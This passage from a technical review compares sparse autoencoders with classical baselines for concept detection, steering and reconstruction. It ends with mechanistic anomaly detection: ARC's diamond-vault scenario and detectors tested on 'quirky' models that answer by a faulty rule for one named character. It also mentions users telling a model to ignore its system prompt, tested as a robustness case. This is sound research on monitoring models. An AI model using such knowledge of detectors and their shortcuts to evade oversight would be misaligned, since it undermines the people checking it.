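So the task hardly requires activations. Wu and colleagues say that word counts exploit statistical biases in text written by language models, and their dataset suggests what some of these might be. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives, while Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives. The positives for a programming concept also answer programming instructions, whereas 70% of the ordinary negatives answer general text instructions. A classifier could therefore separate many positives from ordinary negatives by recognising the genre or which model wrote the text. GPT-4o-mini also wrote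 the hard negatives, which makes authorship a less useful clue, but they are only part of the test set.

The difference in means beats word counts by 0.028, and only that margin is evidence that reading the network helped. The scores for the difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 did not differ significantly from one another.

PCA is as classical as the difference in means, but it did worse than the plain SAE, probably because a concept shared by all the positive examples adds little variance. A related method applies PCA to the differences between randomly paired examples, which don't share content the way contrast pairs do, and it reached only 0.712. Simplicity alone didn't help, and the successful methods all had access to labels or to a capable language model.

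These rankings barely changed when Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives per concept, leaving about 1% of the examples positive. SAEs still did poorly, though one might expect them to do better when concepts are rare, because their latents are rarely active.

### Steering changes the order

Prompting clearly performed best on the steering task. GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt for each concept and could include examples. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that these prompts averaged 93 tokens. It also reran the prompting baseline on Gemma-2-9B, which scored 1.079, compared with 1.075 in the original.

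The difference in means scored 0.239 and the plain SAE scored 0.165, a small difference compared with the gap between either method and prompting. The difference in means did better on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half. At layer 31 of the larger model, it scored 0.158 and the SAE scored 0.140.

ReFT-r1 came closest to prompting among the methods that use a single direction at one layer. Wu and colleagues introduced it along with the benchmark. It learns one direction w for both tasks and gives token t, with activation hₜ, the detection score

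max(0, wᵀhₜ)

During training, it also replaces every activation with

hₜ + m w

where m is the average of the highest few detection scores in the text. Training adjusts w so that this addition makes the positive answers more probable, and penalises detection scores on the remaining tokens. The direction therefore has to change the output as well as recognise the concept.

ReFT-r1 came close to prompting only on the smaller model, where it scored 0.633 at layer 10 and prompting scored 0.698. At layer 31 of the larger model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.401 and prompting scored 1.072.

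### Why good detectors can steer badly

The linear probe is nearly the best method for detecting concepts but nearly the worst for steering them. Detection depends only on whether the score wᵀh differs between texts with and without the concept, while steering depends on how the later layers process h + αw, which the probe's training doesn't take into account.

Suppose the later layers respond to the concept along one direction u, and w is a unit vector at an angle θ to it. Moving the activation a distance s along u by adding w requires a strength of s / cos θ, which also moves the activation sideways by s tan θ. If the cosine between w and u is 0.8, the sideways movement is 0.75s. If it is 0.2, the movement is 4.9s, so most of the intervention disturbs other things. A probe can have a low cosine with u and still classify well, because its weights may include corrections that cancel noise,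 as in the second toy example above.

The steering score penalises this sideways movement. In every method Wu and colleagues examined, stronger steering made answers less relevant to the instruction. A poorly aligned vector needs more strength to bring in the concept, so its answers lose more relevance.

An SAE latent detects a concept with one vector and steers with another, so a latent that detects well may not steer well. Latents chosen using labels for their detection accuracy steered slightly worse than latents matched by description.

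Some of the poor scores also reflect training choices. Wu and colleagues tuned the settings of the vector methods for detection, including the ones they then used for steering. The vector trained to make the positive answers more probable is the clearest case, with an average score of only 0.026. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a vector with the same basic objective, but varied the strength during training and searched widely for good settings. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, this version scored 0.788, compared with 0.024 for the original. The original score is therefore weak evidence of what a single vector can do.

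They also introduced an objective called RePS, which trains the model to prefer the answer with the concept when the vector is added, and the answer without it when the concept's direction is removed from the activations. RePS raised the score to 0.892, still below prompting's 1.075. At layer 10 of the smaller model, however, the RePS vector beat prompting, 0.756 to 0.698.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

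The first defense of SAEs was that AxBench had steered with the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words.

To tell them apart, they multiply a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into word predictions. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the latent most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strongly amplify the latent. They then find the listed token that the model now ranks highest and compute

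(1 − r/V) p

where r is the token's rank, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The full definition subtracts the same quantity without amplification, which is close to zero for a neutral opening. The calculation takes one pass through the model and needs no labelled examples.

Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Input features were common in early layers and output features in late ones. One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it had no effect at moderate strengths and eventually made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had come just before. A layer 22 latent for hair had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

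Arad and colleagues then ran the AxBench steering task on Gemma-2-9B and dropped latents with low output scores.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE in the rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE in the rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

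They describe the gain as two- to threefold, but part of it appeared before they filtered anything. At layer 31, the unfiltered rerun accounts for three quarters of the improvement over AxBench. Filtering multiplied their own unfiltered scores by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge might explain the higher starting point. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini. They also averaged each rating over a concept's five answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench scores each answer first. Suppose one answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another does the reverse, with 0, 2 and 2. Each answer scores zero on its own, but averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first never lowers the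 result, so it favours the rerun over the AxBench scores beside it.

The filtered SAE scores also cover only concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the scores for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting cover all 500. Latents that strongly promote a short list of words may belong to concrete concepts, which could be easier for the other methods too. And the filter doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose latent fails it.

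The diagnosis is better supported than the comparison with other methods. In the same set-up, latents with a larger effect on the output steered better, and in a separate test, random subsets of the same size showed no such gain. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) supports the diagnosis across several tasks and methods, finding that the latents whose activity best tracks a behaviour are not the best ones for steering. It suggests adding latents with similar directions, because SAEs often split one concept among several latents.

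### Relabelling latents from tagged posts

In the other reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attributed the problem to the descriptions. They labelled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured the share of a post's tokens on which each latent was active, and predicted a tag when that share passed a threshold. They scored each pairing of latent and tag with F1, adjusted to make common and rare tags comparable. After removing tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with low output scores, they kept the 50 best-matching pairs.

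Steering with these latents scored much higher than AxBench had reported for SAEs, and on several forums it scored about as well as LoRA. Prompting still did better overall. In one example, the researchers asked Gemma to say "good evening" in French while they amplified a latent for alcohol. Gemma answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly, and this response scored 1.5.

The comparison with LoRA is not like for like, however.

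| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Sampled from automatic descriptions | Tags that users chose |
| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Selection | 500 sampled concepts per layer | 50 best latent–tag pairs |
| Strength | Tuned per concept, on 5 instructions | Tuned per pair, by cross-validation on 20 |
| SAE intervention | Adds the latent's direction | Fixes the latent at a chosen value |
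| Source of the LoRA score | Run on these concepts | Copied from AxBench |

How the latents and concepts were selected matters most. AxBench's label-selected SAE also used labels to match latents to concepts, which didn't improve its steering, but it had to find a latent for every concept on a fixed list. Jørgensen and Hansen chose latents and concepts together, so they could drop any concept without a good latent. Their result shows that some latents steer well towards concepts people recognise, but not that an SAE can steer towards a concept chosen in advance, as LoRA had to in AxBench.

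The new concepts also seem to be easier. Prompting's score rose too when Jørgensen and Hansen reran it on their own labels, possibly because Gemma responds better to short tags than to long descriptions. LoRA might also have improved, but they didn't rerun it. Only the prompting comparison uses the same concepts for both methods, and the SAE still scored lower.

Their ablation suggests that the procedure finds latents that are easier to steer with, besides giving them better descriptions. When they went back to the original descriptions, the latents it had selected still steered better than random ones, even without the output-score filter.

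Two other differences probably matter less. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more instructions to choose it, which makes a bad choice less likely. Fixing a latent at a chosen value is also unlikely to explain the gain, because in AxBench it scored lower than adding the direction (0.088 against 0.165 on average).

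To limit overfitting, they tuned the procedure on seven forums at layer 32 and kept layer 17 and the other four forums for testing. But the method didn't carry over easily to another model, and they report that they couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its SAEs.

They also found cases where the judge seemed too strict. Amplifying a latent labelled "training" made Gemma draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and the judge gave the output zero for the concept. Steering towards Spain produced code with a comment in Spanish, which also got zero. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher ratings than the judge on some measures, but there was no clear evidence of bias towards particular steering methods. A strict judge would lower SAE scores without necessarily changing their rank.

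Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, responded in June 2026 with a satirical song about both SAEs and the causal methods that Potts works on. In accompanying comments, Potts noted that the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration hadn't included a comparison with prompting, and that SAE research often uses human supervision despite being advertised as unsupervised discovery. Potts also estimated that training Gemma Scope's SAEs took $210,000 to $350,000 of computing, and argued that thousands or even millions of small supervised models could cost less, but still thought that researchers had turned against SAEs too abruptly. These criticisms don't contradict the new steering scores, but the one about supervision applies to them because the procedure depends on tags that people supplied.

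### Is prompting a fair rival?

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. Whether this matters depends on the claim being tested. The comparison is a fair test of usefulness, because someone who wants Gemma to write about baseball can use a prompt, and the developers have already done the training that makes it work.

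If steering with a latent works less well than prompting, that isn't evidence against the claim that the latent represents baseball. Amplifying the latent and getting text about baseball shows what the latent does, which a successful prompt can't show. Jørgensen and Hansen see this direct test as the main value of steering with SAEs. They call such steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model, more useful in research than in products. On the concepts they tested, SAE steering introduced the topic almost as well as prompting did, and it fell short mostly because its answers were less fluent or less relevant.

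Vectors can also be more useful than prompts when a user works against the instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this by trying to keep a concept out of a model's answers. Prompts did better when users requested text containing the concept, but vectors suppressed it better when users told the model to ignore its system prompt. With 20 rules on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3, a RePS vector scored 0.734, while a prompt scored 0.275 when it came before the user's message and 0.135 when it came after.

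Prompting no longer has the highest score on AxBench either. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a steering prompt changes the activations at each token of an answer. The change was large at some tokens and tiny at others, whereas the usual method adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore replaced each activation h with

h + α max(0, vᵀh + b) z

where z is the steering direction and the middle factor sets a separate strength for each token. They trained v, b and z to reproduce the activations that the prompt had caused. Applied at every layer, this scored 0.871 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.120 on the 9-billion-parameter one, using the layer 20 concepts. Prompting had scored 0.731 and 1.075. On the smaller model, the gain came with a noticeable loss of relevance.

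Varying the strength by token accounted for only part of the improvement. A constant vector at every layer, trained the same way, reached 0.783 and 1.053. On the larger model, even one constant vector at a single layer scored 0.903, compared with 0.322 for the difference in means. Both have the form h + αw and differ only in how the researchers chose w, so the difference in means understates what a single direction can do. The trained vectors all learned to imitate prompting, though, so they depend on someone writing a prompt that works.

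The lead over prompting also doesn't extend to every kind of instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte tested formatting rules, such as dividing an answer into sections. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of them when prompted and 71.9% with the best activation method. Steering is at a disadvantage here because some of the rules include a number, which a single learned direction can't specify. With both a prompt and a learned vector, the model followed 93.1%.

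## Do learned features beat random directions and PCA on the standard scores?

Many methods can attempt detection and steering, so these tasks are good tests of whether an SAE is useful. Researchers who design SAEs mostly report four other scores, and have often taken high values as a sign that the latents match real features of the network. Random directions and PCA can serve as baselines for these scores too.

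### What the four scores measure

Explained variance, defined earlier, measures how closely the SAE rebuilds the activations.

In an automatic interpretability rating, one language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and a second uses the description to predict which other texts activate it. Korznikov and colleagues gave the second model 50 texts that activated the latent and 50 that didn't, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

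Sparse probing trains the same kind of SAE probe as the 113-dataset test, but on only one or a few latents. A high score suggests that the concept has its own latent.

RAVEL tests causal editing. Researchers encode the token "Paris" with the SAE, swap in some latent values from "Tokyo", and decode the result. After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

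### Recovering features that researchers planted

One way to check these scores is to use artificial activations, whose true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones to match the data. They measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest latent.

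In the simpler version, all features were equally common. Three of the four SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for every input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

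The more realistic version made a few features common and most rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. In this experiment, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. Explained variance therefore gives little weight to most of the features an SAE misses. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same three designs also failed when every feature was equally common. They had found other directions that rebuilt the activations reasonably well.

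TopK's success shows that the features were recoverable in the simple version. But on real activations TopK had no advantage over random baselines, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its success was an artefact of the simplified data. By the same reasoning, the other designs' failure might not carry over to real activations either.

The artificial space was also very crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature's nearest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. In *SynthSAEBench* that cosine is about 0.15, which the paper estimates is comparable to the crowding from a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues repeated their test on that benchmark. With 20 active latents, TopK explained 90% of the variance and its average best cosine was 0.64. The other three designs explained 77% to 84%, with average best cosines of 0.31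 to 0.44. The ranking of the designs is less certain, because Matryoshka came last in this test but recovered features best in *SynthSAEBench*'s own experiments.

*SynthSAEBench* also found that as the features became more crowded, matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance, but their latents matched the true features less well. These SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains of the activation. They improved reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

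### Autoencoders with random parts

Real activations come with no list of true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore used null baselines, training SAEs in the usual way but holding one part at or near its random starting values:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent's direction stays random, and only the encoder learns when to activate it.
- With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random direction, and training sets only its threshold and its decoder direction.
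- With a soft-frozen decoder, directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points.

If high standard scores show that an SAE has learned real features, a fully trained SAE should easily beat all three baselines. In the main results, for a BatchTopK SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the scores were close. The best baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing.

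No single baseline achieved all of these scores. The probing score came from a frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, which reached only 0.66 on probing. The table gives averages over three seeds where the paper reports them. The scores were measured with about 160 latents active at a time.

| What training could change | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
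|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (ordinary SAE) | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Encoder, and directions within cosine 0.8 of their start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Encoder, and directions within cosine 0.9 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Encoder, and directions within cosine 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Encoder only, uniformly random directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Encoder only, random directions matching the data's covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
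| Decoder and thresholds only | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

A direction of length 1 that has a cosine of 0.8 with its random start r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is a unit vector perpendicular to r, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose u freely. In 2,304 dimensions, r is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. By turning u towards the feature, training can therefore raise the latent's cosine with it to about 0.6, far beyond what chance would produce.

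Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any random starting direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They infer that soft-frozen latents are very unlikely to align with real features. The calculation rules out a latent that points exactly at the feature, but not one that points partly towards it.

The table suggests that this learned part matters a great deal. At a cosine of 0.95, its length is at most 0.31. Allowing that much movement raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. Removing the constraint adds only another 0.16 and 0.04. The soft-frozen tie on editing is therefore good evidence that small learned adjustments are enough, but it is poor evidence that random directions would be enough without them.

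Korznikov and colleagues suspect something close to this, which they call lazy training. An SAE may get most of its performance from small adjustments to random directions. In one ordinary training run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the steps, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions were still near their starting points. They take this as a sign that training discovers few new directions. But a small adjustment can still move a direction towards a real feature, and these scores don't measure whether it does.

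### Which ties hold up?

Trained SAEs reconstruct clearly better than fully frozen ones. The trained SAE explained 85% of the variance, while the best fully frozen versions of the JumpReLU design explained 58% with a frozen decoder and about 60% with a frozen encoder.

Editing scores also separate the trained SAE from the frozen baselines if 0.5 is treated as the score for doing nothing. The frozen decoder scores 0.56, a gain of 0.06, which is about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain. The frozen encoder, whose decoder directions are learned, achieves about two thirds of the trained SAE's gain. Korznikov and colleagues also tested layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, where the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52 and the trained SAEs 0.51 to 0.53. Those near-ties are uninformative because even the trained SAEs could barely edit anything.

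The probing result is harder to dismiss, but a frozen decoder is the wrong baseline for it. Probing uses only how active each latent is, which depends on the encoder, and this baseline still trains the encoder. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test, and it scored 0.64 against the trained SAE's 0.72, so training did help.

Even so, 0.64 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. Among 73,728 random detectors, a few will happen to track a concept, and the labels are used to select the best one. Random probes similarly showed that 50% was too low a baseline for evaluating CCS.

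The same distinction applies to interpretability, which also depends on when a latent is active. The soft-frozen SAE, which has a learned encoder, scored nearly as well as the trained SAE. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, though some latents in the frozen SAEs still had sensible descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

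Chanin estimated that two single scores for one-latent probing must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, so the headline gap between 0.69 and 0.72 could be measurement noise. The same noise could just as easily hide a real difference.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own significance tests, comparing trained SAEs with five frozen versions of each of two designs in three layers. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. They say it had no significant advantage in roughly a quarter of the probing and editing comparisons, but their counts give 19 of 60, nearly a third. The counts somewhat overstate the trained SAEs' advantage because they include poor versions of the baselines, one of which explained none of the variance and classified at chance.

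The abstract's statement that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" is therefore true only of the best baseline for each score. The paper's main conclusion, that high scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features, is narrower and better supported. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and propose the baselines as a routine check for new designs. They don't claim to have confirmed why the baselines do so well.

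A high probing score is some evidence that an SAE has recovered the true features, but it can't show that recovery is complete. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data and compared their probing scores with how well they had recovered the true features. For concepts that the SAEs could be expected to cover at least in part, the rank correlation was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the type of concept and the number of latents. But with 16 latents and simple concepts, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their average cosine with the matched true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

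Spurious correlation removal, another common score, did worse. It measures how well deleting latents removes a bias from a classifier. A perfect dictionary, which Chanin built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Another null baseline trains the SAE fully but randomises the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they randomised all the weights except the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. In a third, they used the models as they were before training.

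The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model describe them. The language model was then given texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marks were in the right places. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding in a trained network with fresh random noise, so that a repeated token got a different embedding each time, and scores fell to near chance.

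The control suggests where the interpretable latents come from. Text is already sparse, because each position holds one token from a large vocabulary, and a random network can preserve that structure. If an activation x is a sparse combination Dz of some directions, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which is the same sparse combination z of new directions. An SAE can recover z without the network having learned anything. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

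A latent that responds to the word "dog" in a random network is detecting something real, because the activations do contain information about that word. But the result shows that a good interpretability rating doesn't imply that the model learned what the latent detects. Heap and colleagues first released the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the later title shifts the emphasis from SAEs to the metrics. They state that they are not claiming SAEs capture no more from trained networks than from random ones.

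They also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if latents there represented more abstract concepts. In random networks, latents continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. A simple count of tokens thus showed a difference between trained and random networks that the interpretability rating did not.

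Two earlier results seem to conflict with the overlap. A 2023 Anthropic study found that interpretability ratings did separate trained from random transformers, but it used one-layer models. Heap and colleagues also found a clear gap in their smallest models, and it narrowed as the models grew. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that words are both rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare, so a random network has less structure in its input to pass on. That is plausible, but it means the overlap may be specific to language.

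### Where PCA clearly loses

PCA is the natural classical rival at reconstruction, since it gives the smallest error for a fixed set of directions, but an SAE can use different directions for every token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, separated these effects by comparing three methods that each used 64 coefficients per token:

- Fixed PCA used the same 64 components for every token.
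- Adaptive PCA used whichever 64 components were largest for that token.
- A TopK SAE used 64 latents from a dictionary four times as large as the number of dimensions.

The comparison excludes the first principal component, for reasons explained below. The table gives the share of the remaining variance that each method did not explain, so lower is better.

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
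|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

The SAE scored best on all nine models tested. For Gemma-2-9B, choosing components separately for each token reduced the unexplained share by 0.09, and moving from PCA to the SAE reduced it by another 0.22.

The second step combines two changes. The SAE has 14,336 directions instead of 3,584, and it learns directions suited to sparse use, which needn't be perpendicular. Identifying one direction among four times as many takes two extra bits, which the coefficient count leaves out.

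Size alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. In a separate set of runs, Delisle and Tan halved the GPT-2 dictionary, and the unexplained share rose only from 0.15 to 0.18, still about half of adaptive PCA's 0.36. An SAE with only 32 active latents also left 0.18 unexplained. The frozen decoders had 32 directions for every dimension, yet in Gemma-2-2B they explained far less variance than an SAE with learned directions.

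This is good evidence that activations have sparse structure that PCA can't exploit and that SAEs learn some of it. It doesn't show that each latent is a real feature, since SAEs in the synthetic tests reconstructed the data well but recovered almost none of the true features.

### A few huge activations

The first principal component needs separate treatment because of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. These activations help the model direct its attention. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, they put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along one direction.

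If w is the share of variance along that direction, the unexplained share splits into two parts:

U = w U₁ + (1 − w) U₂

where U₁ is the unexplained share along the first component and U₂ is the unexplained share of everything else. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.9989. The SAE rebuilt the first component almost perfectly, so U₁ was close to zero, but U₂ was 0.33. The total was therefore only 0.0004, and the SAE could claim to explain 99.96% of the variance while missing a third of everything outside one direction. PCA with a single component would have explained 99.89%. On the usual score, then, one classical direction nearly ties with the SAE in this model, and the SAE's real advantage becomes visible only after that direction is removed.

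How much this matters depends on how researchers prepare the activations. For the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which Kantamneni and colleagues and Smith and colleagues used, the unexplained share outside the first component was typically a few percent higher than the total unexplained share. It was about twice as high for the newer Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 times as high for Qwen Scope. The Qwen Scope difference nearly disappeared when Delisle and Tan excluded tokens with extreme activations, as Qwen Scope's developers had done in training.

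Massive activations also distort judgements about which latents matter. Suppose v is the dominant direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it. An SAE can use two latents with directions

d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u

d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u

When both are equally active, their sideways parts cancel and only v remains. Since this works for any u, different training runs can produce different pairs. If a researcher deletes one latent to test its importance, nothing cancels the other's sideways part, which then disrupts the model, so both latents look important.

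In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents by this test had no close match in an SAE trained from a different seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Delisle and Tan propose subtracting the first principal component, training the SAE on the remainder, and adding the component back afterwards. This raised the share of GPT-2's top 50 latents with a match from 5.5% to 73%. It also reduced the unexplained share outside the first component by 34% in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the other models, so one PCA component and an SAE together did better than the SAE alone.

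The repair did little to improve the dictionary as a whole. Across models, only 44% to 68% of latents had a match in another run. An unmatched latent could still be real, because two SAEs could find different real features. But if a third or more of the latents depend on the random seed, good reconstruction alone can't justify treating each one as a feature the network uses.

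## Do mechanistic anomaly detectors beat distance from the mean?

Probing, steering and reconstruction all start from a target that researchers know in advance, but a monitor for unusual behaviour may have to work without one. The classical solution is to flag inputs whose activations have a large Mahalanobis distance from the mean activation on trusted inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to improve on this by flagging outputs that the model produced for an unusual reason.

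### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, posed the problem in 2022 with a thought experiment. A vault holds a diamond, and an AI model predicts what the cameras in the vault will record over the next hour. The model may predict pictures of a diamond because the diamond will stay where it is, or because a robber will leave a fake or tamper with the cameras. Someone who sees only the predictions can't tell these cases apart.

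ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes starting from a trusted set of cases in which the diamond actually stays in place. Researchers would look for an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why it predicts an unchanged picture in those cases, then check whether the same explanation accounts for its prediction on a new input. If a robber swaps in a perfect fake, the picture stays the same because the fake looks identical, not because the diamond was left undisturbed.

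Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. ARC points out that a model might process an unusual input in the normal way, or an ordinary-looking input in an abnormal way. This is why ARC expected that looking at the model's internal mechanism would help detect anomalies.

ARC had not settled on a definition of "explanation", and none of the detectors below uses one. They rely on measurements that might change when the mechanism changes. The simplest of these is the position of an activation, so Mahalanobis distance is a natural baseline for detectors that use more elaborate measurements.

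### Models with two ways of answering

To test such detectors, researchers need a model known to use two mechanisms. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. For example, Bob adds 1 to the first digit of every sum, so he gets 36 for 12 + 14, and he judges whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by its longitude.

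The detector could learn only from Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset. It then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. This jump in difficulty imitates situations where people can check a model's answers only on easy problems.

Mallen and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to predict Alice's answers. For each question, they combined the probes' outputs into a vector with one number per layer and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the average for Alice's easy questions. With LDA probes, the mean AUROC over 11 tasks was 0.95. On the eight tasks where the models behaved clearly differently for Bob, it was at least 0.994. The type of probe made little difference, and even the PCA method that rivalled CCS gave 0.91.

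The early success of mechanistic anomaly detection was therefore a success for distance from the mean. But a detector could do well on the test by reacting to the name "Bob", which never appeared in the trusted data.

### Looking at which parts produced the answer

EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the work on quirky models, removed the shortcut by using many names for each character. The trusted questions used four Alice-like names, and the test questions used twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. The original detector did significantly worse on this version, so the group tried alternatives on the model Mistral 7B.

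Some of these used attribution patching, which estimates how much each attention head contributed to an answer. (Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens.) If a is a head's output on the current question, ā is its average output, and g is the gradient of the model's preference for "Yes" over "No", then replacing a with ā would change the preference by about

gᵀ(ā − a)

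The estimates for all the heads in a layer form a vector that describes what the answer depended on. This vector is closer to a mechanism than the activation is. A related set of features, probe shift, also accounts for how the replacements would affect a probe trained to predict the model's answer.

EleutherAI scored each set of features mainly by Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the trusted points are around a new point with how crowded they are around its neighbours. The table gives the mean AUROC over the quirky tasks.

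| Features | Mahalanobis distance | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.871 | 0.846 |
| Attribution | 0.805 | 0.849 |
| Probe shift | 0.848 | 0.853 |

The simplest combination came first. Adding attribution or probe-shift features to the activations gave 0.843 to 0.854, so it didn't help either. Two less similar methods did much worse. A probe trained on common misconceptions scored 0.642, and a test of whether rephrasing the question changed the answer scored 0.506.

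The lead is not secure, however. In the full grid of features and scoring rules in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations has a mean AUROC of 0.816 instead of 0.871, which would move it from first to last among the six combinations in the table. The other five differ by at most 0.022 between the grid and the table. The averages are best read as a rough tie.

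They also hide large differences between tasks. On arithmetic, all three sets of features scored 0.88 or higher with the local outlier factor. The table shows Mistral's results on the other tasks, after combining the scores from different layers.

| Task | Activations | Attribution | Probe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Natural language inference | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
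| Population of a city | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
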